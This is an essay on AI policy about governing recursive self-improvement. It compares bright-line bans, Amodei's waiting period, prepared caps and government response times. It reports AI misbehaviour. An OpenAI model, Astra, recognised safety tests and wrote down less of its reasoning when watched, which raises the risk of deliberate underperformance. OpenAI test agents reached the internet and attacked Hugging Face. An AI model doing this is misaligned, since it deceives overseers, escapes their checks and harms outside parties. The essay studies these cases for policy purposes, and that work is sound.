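The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that works on emerging security threats, is trying to write a usable definition of recursive self-improvement. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced the project in August, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute and with a grant of $875,000. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires that an AI system become able to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to be meaningfully more capable,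 and then use the improved version to make further improvements. A single AI-designed speedup would not count, but a loop that people supervise could, because the definition does not mention human involvement. Regulators would still have to decide how much improvement is "meaningful".

IST expects self-improvement to emerge through many gradual changes to models, their tools and the systems that coordinate groups of agents. In December, Jackson asked in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Regulators could act on the second question before anyone settles the first. The same model might need few safeguards as a coding assistant and many more if it could launch training runs. IST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on which signs should trigger closer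 monitoring or a pause.

*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, makes a more specific proposal. It sorts AI's role in research into five levels and attaches a rule to each.

| Level | What the AI does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
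| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, with compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Carries out full recursive self-improvement | A ban in principle on unsupervised development, with international evaluation of any experiment |

The scheme would also stop any one system from running every stage of the loop and would require people to approve every major change before deployment. It would still need definitions, but a mistake would usually do less harm than under a single ban. Putting Tarn one level too high, for example, would lead to extra audits rather than a prohibition. A graduated scheme can also include something close to a bright line as its top level.

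Regulators might struggle to tell when a company has reached that level. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes another five-level scale, by researchers in China who want to chart a path to "the last AI built by humans". Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, notes that their paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built.

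### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably change the world as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Hospitals and other safety-critical organisations move even more slowly, partly because regulators require evidence first.

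Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual progress to give society time to find and correct many of AI's problems. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, along with research that reduces uncertainty. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands because these would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

Their account of adoption is persuasive for hospitals and factories but applies less well to AI companies. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator's approval. Fist and Khan note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the damage from many ordinary misuses of AI but would not prevent a self-improvement loop inside a company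 from producing a dangerous system.

### Whether society responds in proportion to the danger

Many gradualists also expect people to take AI more seriously as it becomes more dangerous. Voters and politicians who ignore a hypothetical risk may act quickly once it has hurt someone, so forecasters who assume concern will stay at today's level will exaggerate the danger. Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive," responding to the public's impulses.

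Governments did respond to AI in 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that after a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement that people must always retain control over AI. More AI-assisted attacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined. A planned law would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

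The United States acted faster but with less care. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Claude Fable model offline for a few weeks. In *AI #175*, thezvi calls this a fiasco and says officials acted on a misunderstanding and gave 90 minutes' notice. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, agrees that the reasons were poor but welcomes the precedent because it shows a government can stop an AI system.

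These cases support the view that governments will act, but not that they will act in proportion to the danger. Britain responded to visible harm, and a self-improvement loop inside a company might cause no visible harm until late. American officials misunderstood the danger they were responding to. A frightened public may also demand a fixed limit instead of an adjustable one, and Burnham himself asked nations to draw "a line in the sand". Fist and Khan cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of the badly designed policy that could follow, and this risk is one of their reasons for preparing better options early.

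### How gradual automation could turn into fast progress

The gradualist case is weakest at the point where AI takes over the last parts of research. In a comment on Ball's February essay in Hyperdimensional, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that today's AI speeds up research only modestly, probably by less than 50%. He expected a dramatic acceleration around the time of full automation, which he thought was probably still some years away. A long period of modest gains would fit both his forecast and the gradualist one.

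Automating half of research is like doubling the staff, and the same reasoning shows why the acceleration could come late. If AI instantly does a share s of the work, research runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Suppose Tarn automates another tenth of its research every three months, starting from half. Its speed rises from 2 times the human pace to 2.5, then to 3.3, 5 and 10. The last of these steps adds ten times as much speed as the first, so a regulator who projected the first two steps forward would badly underestimate the fourth. A shortage of chips for experiments could keep the pace well below these figures.

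Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, in which progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. A regulator who reviewed Tarn's cap every three months would then see between six months' and five years' worth of progress, measured at the earlier pace, between reviews.

Paul Christiano took the gradualist side against Yudkowsky but now predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, and thinks people should probably slow down now (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He may still hold his earlier view, since his definition of a slow takeoff allowed for explosive growth at the end.

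The Huxiu article makes a similar objection even though it proposes a graduated scheme. It argues that strengthening safeguards as risks grow works only if the risks appear gradually, and that automation also makes people less able to notice them. A regulator could partly address this by tying the cap to the share of research that people still do. At Tarn, that share would fall steadily from half to a tenth, giving a clearer signal in the early quarters than research speed. However, Sarma and colleagues found that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, so regulators would first have to require them to report it.

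## Speed limits, conditional bans and views that break the pairing

Many people who expect a fast loop want a ban, and many who expect gradual progress want adjustable limits, but there are prominent exceptions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes that AI progress sped up drastically around the summer of 2026, yet he rejects both a ban and a pause and wants a speed limit. Twenty-two authors who take an intelligence explosion seriously recommend limits that governments would prepare now and activate if evidence shows they are needed. Others choose a rule based on questions that have little to do with speed, such as whether China would also stop and whether anyone could check that it had.

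### Amodei's waiting period

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which came out in June, Amodei wrote that another year or two on existing trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November and sets out five principles for legislation. The leading AI companies would have to:

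- assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents
- submit models to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with the government able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk
- give embedded outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have
- wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors
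- stop training or deploying models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security

The threshold rule and Khanna's bill are both conditional bans, which lift once a company meets the conditions. Someone has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and critics doubt that anyone can yet do so reliably. The waiting period requires less judgment because officials can check compliance by counting days.

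Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build its own, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. To separate the two, he proposes a period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use its new model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

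The comparison is a good one. Suppose Tarn, the invented company, needs T days to build a new model with the previous one's help, and the law then makes it wait W days before the new model may help build the next one. Each generation takes at least T + W days. If T is 90 days, a 90-day wait cuts Tarn from about four generations a year to two. If automation shrinks T to 10 days, Tarn could produce about 36 generations a year without the wait but fewer than four with it. The wait slows the loop most when the loop is fastest, and it gives regulators more warning time. However, it doesn't limit how much better each generation is. Tarn's staff and older models could also keep working during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest.

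Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. If T is 10 days, a 14-day wait would allow Tarn about 15 generations a year, roughly four times as many as a 90-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the choice of 14 days instead of the recommended 60 to 90 with pressure from investors. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

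He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. None of these reasons depends on how fast AI improves, so a person who shares them could expect an intelligence explosion within a year and still prefer a speed limit to a ban.

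### Objections from both sides

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, likes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay each measure would cause.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
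|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could weaken his version by improving its models in many small steps. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company's research continues in the meantime, so the run starts later but with better methods.

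Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. Although he expects an intelligence explosion, he also favors an adjustable cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research, which he prefers to rules that depend on judging each model's safety.

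Andrew Yoon of CivAI also finds the proposed wait too short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's premise that careful engineering will make the risks acceptable, saying Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

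Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping its 14-day rule, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work. A law with inspectors would help with the first problem, but the second would remain because some safety research also makes AI more capable, as Dean Ball concedes. An engineer at Tarn who asked a new model to find out why it makes mistakes could call the project safety research and then use the answer to train a better model.

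Opponents of regulation worry about the people who would enforce the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but never how to ensure that the regulators who could shut it down are trustworthy too. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. This second objection is weaker because, as Michael Parekh notes in his newsletter, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would not have to wait before using its own models. It could still suffer if the leading companies shaped the definition of the frontier to suit themselves.

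Lifland responds to the worry about officials by arguing that contested judgments are unavoidable and that a government, despite its faults, would weigh the public's interest better than the companies would.

### Limits that governments prepare before they need them

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes a broader set of proposals. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think a software-driven explosion is possible, partly because published estimates of r are above 1, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

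They deal with the uncertainty by having governments prepare limits early and activate them as evidence about the benefits and risks emerges. Progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to write the rules and build the means of enforcing them beforehand. This preparation would shorten response time without committing anyone to a ban.

One limit they ask policymakers to consider is a cap on how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period. Amodei's wait doesn't limit the size of the increase. Suppose a regulator measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and lets that length double no more than once a quarter. Tarn then finds a method that quadruples it. Under a waiting period, Tarn could sell the new model immediately and use it in research 90 days later. Under the cap, Tarn would have to hold the model back until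 the next quarter or deploy a weaker version.

A limit also needs a trustworthy measurement. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose and appear to be within the limit. Regulators might have to rely on other measures, such as how much computing power a new training method saves.

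Chan and colleagues suggest other conditions for continued development, including robust monitoring of automated research and consultation with a wider range of people. They also want governments to work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads, and to consider requiring some tests to run on isolated networks. To know when to act, governments would need companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their algorithms improve.

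The authors recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. They do not propose a number for the cap or say who should decide when the evidence is strong enough to activate it. These gaps are understandable in a paper with so many authors from companies, universities and policy groups, but a legislature would have to fill them.

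### Fast progress without a ban

Some people expect rapid progress and oppose a ban because they think rivals would break it. Rodriguez describes how, each week that one company holds back, a competitor can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first even if they all think a slowdown would be safer. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A national law could solve this problem among American companies, but not between countries.

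Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese Communist Party. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". She puts China's best models about six and a half months behind, but replies that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power and that China is keeping up only with American help.

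A slowdown may also shrink the American lead less than Sacks implies. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs and copying methods that American companies have shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. On these estimates, a two-month delay from Amodei's waiting period would fit within the lead, but a ban lasting several years would not unless China accepted it too.

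The size of the US lead over China may not determine whether Washington is willing to slow down. Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China comes partly from things other than measured capability, such as China's ambitions and resources, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit.

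An international ban would need a way to detect cheating, and detection would have to be more reliable if the loop is fast. Suppose a government gains G if it secretly runs the loop and escapes detection, and loses P if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability d, cheating has a negative expected value when d × P is greater than (1 − d) × G, which means that d must exceed G / (G + P). If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheating. If a fast loop makes the gain nine times the penalty, they have to catch more than 90%. The prospect of explosive progress therefore strengthens the case for a ban but also gives reason to doubt that it would hold.

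Supporters of a ban would dispute the value of G. If a government expects to lose control of the AI it builds in secret, it gains little by cheating, and even imperfect inspections might be enough to deter it. Whether a treaty can work therefore depends heavily on whether governments see an uncontrolled loop as a prize or a danger to themselves.

Detection would also be difficult, because inspectors looking for a software-only loop would have to find out what existing chips were computing. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in June when it raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Scientific American reported that, according to Anthropic, the leading companies would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. The Council on Foreign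 Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* takes the warning seriously but argues that Anthropic understated how hard the technology will be to control.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to rely on deterrence. They take seriously the possibility that automated researchers could compress a decade of AI progress into about a year. They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The prospect of sabotage would give states a reason not to make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy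 with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

This approach works rather like an unwritten ban, enforced by rivals instead of inspectors, and it doesn't need a treaty. But a state can sabotage a project only if it knows about it, and a loop running inside an ordinary data centre gives off few signs. If the loop is fast, a rival might learn about it too late. Sabotage could also start a war, and Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive advantage might push rivals into pre-emptive action. They want countries to clarify in advance whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research.

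Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes a pause for a different reason. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he says that AI is already moving too fast for institutions and may soon move too fast for its creators, but he thinks a country that halted its progress would have to resume later from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of development as security and resilience improve or fall behind. He admits that nobody has worked out how to do this, and fears that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody designs a better one.

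### Gradual progress with a fixed line

A person who expects gradual progress can accept a bright line if it prohibits something that nobody does yet. Ball, for example, supports laws to keep people in control of how AI develops its successors. By the earlier calculation about an early ban, if a gradualist puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the chance that a graduated limit would prevent it at 90%, a ban is worthwhile only if the extra loss it causes is less than a thousandth of the loss from permanently losing control. A ban on all AI assistance in research would probably fail this test, but a narrow ban on self-improvement without people might pass.

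The ban would become more of a burden as companies approached the line. A gradualist who accepted it while the burden was small might want to repeal it just when it began to restrain someone, especially if AI systems still seemed safe at that point. A company that planned to cross the line would lobby for repeal too. A ban that is only a small burden today may therefore provide less protection than its wording suggests, unless lawmakers make it hard to repeal.

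Researchers at the Institute for Progress are less confident than Ball that progress will be gradual, but they also look for measures that would do little harm if the danger never appears. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say it is unclear how much automated research will accelerate AI. They would specify in advance the thresholds at which it is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Meanwhile, they want policies that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and do not put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. Like Le Pogam, they also worry about creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its powers.

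A person can support slowing AI development because they want AI to advance quickly. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

### What AI researchers said about red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers some evidence on how beliefs about an intelligence explosion relate to support for red lines. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits, a start-up and large technology companies. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, what risks they saw,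 and whether there were red lines AI should not cross. Some participants also heard about a proposed treaty, based on the Beijing scientists' statement, to stop AI from copying or improving itself autonomously.

Twenty of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Opinions on red lines were split. If concern about a self-improvement loop led directly to support for a prohibition, a group this worried would probably have been more united. But Field and colleagues report views on red lines only by type of employer, not by whether each person expected explosive growth, so their study cannot show how closely that expectation is linked to support for red lines.

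Several participants clearly broke the pairing. One nonprofit researcher thought that automated research would speed up other threats and that secret use of AI inside companies was a big risk, yet preferred mandatory reporting to hard red lines. A former company researcher, who had been impressed by the speed of AI progress while working at the company, worried that an early red line would block useful work and a late one would be useless. A researcher at a leading company opposed fixed thresholds for the usual gradualist reason, saying that AI might soon reach one and that it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

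Their practical objections apply whether progress is fast or slow. A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, may not track the danger well, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Another former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", meaning that a crude rule can't be adjusted to the circumstances but is clear to everyone.

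The study defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if AI crosses it. That response could be a tighter cap instead of a prohibition, so interviewees who supported red lines did not necessarily support a ban.

The sample also limits what the study can show. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may have favoured people who already worried about self-improvement. One author did the thematic coding alone, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts. The study's summary says almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. The interviews took place before the Hugging Face incident and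 METR's findings about Anthropic, which may have changed some participants' views of the speed of progress and the need for a line.

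## Warning time against response time

One former company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought a red line drawn late would be useless. A graduated limit also comes too late if warning time, from the first reliable sign of a fast loop to the danger, is shorter than response time. A faster takeoff shortens warning time without making legislatures respond any faster.

### How acceleration shortens the warning

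Suppose, for illustration, that AI progressing at its ordinary pace would take three years to get from the first sign of a dangerous capability to the capability itself. Dividing those 36 months by the acceleration factor gives the warning time. A factor of 2 leaves 18 months, and a factor of 10 leaves 3.6 months. The table compares these times with a legislature that takes 12 months to pass a law and bring it into force, and with an agency that already has the legal power to act and needs only two months.

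| Acceleration factor | Warning time (months) | Left over after a 12-month response | Left over after a 2-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 24 | 34 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 4.8 months too late | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 months too late | 1.6 |

The break-even factor is the distance to the danger, measured in months of ordinary progress, divided by the response time. It is 3 for the legislature and 18 for the agency. Two people who both expect AI progress to become five times faster could therefore disagree about whether a graduated limit can work, because one has a legislature in mind and the other an agency.

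Warning time depends as much on how far off the dangerous capability is when the first sign appears as on how much progress speeds up. If the capability were only nine months of ordinary progress away at that point, a law that takes 12 months would come too late even with no acceleration. Someone who expects steady progress still needs a reason to think the sign will come early.

A constant factor is also a simplification, because a self-reinforcing loop keeps getting faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed near the values estimated from past AI research, and nothing else held the loop back, the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the pace rose from the ordinary rate to that level by the same percentage every month, the 36 months of ordinary progress would take about 13 and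 a half months, and a law that takes 12 months to pass would arrive with six weeks to spare. But an official who checked halfway through those 13 and a half months would find that AI had covered less than a third of the distance, and might reasonably conclude there was plenty of time.

Late detection also shortens the warning time. If a company ran at twice the ordinary pace for a year before anyone outside noticed, it would cover 24 of the 36 months of progress, and the remaining 12 would take only six calendar months at the same speed. METR published its estimate for Anthropic about a year after the company's pace rose, so a delay of this length is realistic.

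### How quickly governments and companies reacted

New York's RAISE Act takes effect about eighteen months after legislators approved it in June 2025. State procedure gave Governor Kathy Hochul until the end of the year to act on it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and she signed it on 19 December. The technology industry used the interval to press for changes. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders only partly strengthened. Hochul signed the resulting amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

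That is about 18 months from passage to effect, not counting the time it took to write and pass the bill. In the illustration above, an acceleration factor of 2 would have used up the entire warning time. Legislators also weakened the law during the delay.

Some of this slowness was a choice. California's governor signed SB 53, a similar law, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). A legislature could therefore bring a limit into force about three months after signature, though companies would have less time to prepare.

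A law already in force may also fail to cover the conduct in question. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. Chan and colleagues find that the reporting laws in force either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what the company must report. Europe's response time to a self-improvement loop would have to include the time needed to amend the Act.

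Governments move much faster with powers they already have. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5, as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited existing national security authorities. The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June.

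Officials could act in three days because they used a tool designed for another purpose, and they could lift the limit as quickly as they had imposed it. The tool was an export control, which governs who may use a model. The order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to DW, but as described it would not have stopped American employees from using the same models to build the next ones.

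### OpenAI's eleven weeks

The most detailed record of a company's response time comes from the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's investigation found that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company therefore had about six weeks to respond after the first sign, and eleven days after the second alert, before the main part of the attack began. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to The Next Web.

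Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it reacted quickly. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately paused work in its research clusters in which leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI gives no start date for this pause, but described it on 18 August as already completed, so it probably began by about 4 August, some three weeks after the attack ended. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The training pause therefore probably began about ten weeks after the first sign in late May, and the public learned of it after more than eleven.

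Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, because it had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber abilities. The interval is therefore only a rough measure of how long the company took to react to one event.

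OpenAI then rewrote its procedure, which had let the evaluation continue unless someone decided to stop it. Its monitoring system is now meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

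An hour is a short response time, but the alarm detects things like unauthorised access and data theft. Faster research doesn't breach any security boundary, so a company whose agents had begun to double its rate of progress would receive no alert. Managers would have to detect the acceleration from slower and vaguer evidence, and it would also be good commercial news.

Competitors can also read the same events differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, in the week OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. If every company sets its own trigger, the response time that matters is that of the slowest company able to run a dangerous loop.

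### Limits that loosen as the threshold approaches

Companies can respond to approaching danger by changing the limit. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third. When it released such a model in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the warning-sign evaluations it had also promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

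A larger change followed in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to control them, but it withdrew that promise in a policy update, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. On paper, a promise to pause gives a company a very short response time, because it has made the decision in advance. Anthropic withdrew the promise about four months after its progress sped up, by METR's dating. Nothing shows that the faster progress led to the withdrawal, but a graduated system needs limits to tighten as progress speeds up.

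Advocates of a ban can cite this as evidence that adjustable limits loosen under pressure, but the promise to pause did not hold either, and it looked more like a bright line than a graduated limit. Both kinds of rule need someone outside the company who can refuse changes to them.

### How unlikely a fast loop can be and still justify a ban

Lawmakers have to choose a policy before anyone knows the acceleration factor. A loop is "fast" if it would outrun the graduated limit, and "gradual" otherwise. Let p be the probability that the loop is fast. Let C be the loss an early ban causes if the loop is gradual and the ban was unnecessary. Let H be the harm the ban averts if the loop is fast, minus the loss it causes in that case.

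If lawmakers ban self-improvement now, their expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If they rely on the graduated limit, it is p × H. The ban is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose H is 19 times C. The threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and a person who gives a fast loop a one-in-ten chance should favour the ban while thinking it 90% likely to prove unnecessary. Now suppose H is only four times C. The threshold rises to 20%, and the same person should oppose it. The estimate of p has not moved. (The earlier calculation for an early ban charged its cost in every outcome, whereas C here counts only if progress turns out to be gradual.)

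The formula can also lead someone who expects a fast loop to oppose a ban. Such a person might put the chance of a fast loop at 60% but value the harm a ban would avert at a third of the harm it would cause, perhaps because a rival country would run the loop anyway. The threshold for supporting a ban is then 75%, so this person should oppose it.

Whether a takeoff counts as "fast" depends on the response time. In the example, if the response takes 12 months, any factor above 3 is too fast for the limit. If it takes two months, only factors above 18 are. A policymaker might give a 30% chance to a factor above 3 and a 5% chance to a factor above 18. If H is four times C, the threshold is 20%, so with the same beliefs about takeoff speed, she should support a ban if her country needs 12 months to pass a law from scratch and oppose it if an existing agency can respond in two months.

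This is the main argument for preparing limits early, as Chan and colleagues recommend. They also want governments to write emergency plans for extreme AI progress and to integrate AI safely into their own policy work, so that institutions respond faster. A prepared agency would weaken the case for a ban, but anyone who doubts that governments will prepare should keep using the higher probability.

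The value of p is disputed, since it depends partly on whether software gains can sustain themselves on a fixed stock of chips. H is even harder to estimate. If it includes human extinction, some people will give it a value so large that almost any p justifies a ban, and the formula then does little more than restate their view. People with moderate estimates can use it to see which of their numbers would have to change to reverse their conclusion.

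### What an irreversible choice adds

An expected-value calculation treats the decision as a single choice made today, but lawmakers can also wait and learn. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave economists a reason to value waiting. A government that preserves a wilderness can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. The OECD defines the value of waiting in such cases, called "quasi-option value", as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

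Delaying an AI loop can be much better than allowing it now, even when allowing it now has a positive expected value. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loop would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe, which has a probability of 70%, and a permanent loss of 20 if it isn't. The expected value of allowing it now is 7 − 6, or 1, so a government that had to decide once and for all would allow it. If a year's delay would reduce the gain by 2 but reveal whether the loop is safe, the government could wait and allow only a safe one, for an expected value of 0.7 × 8, or 5.6.

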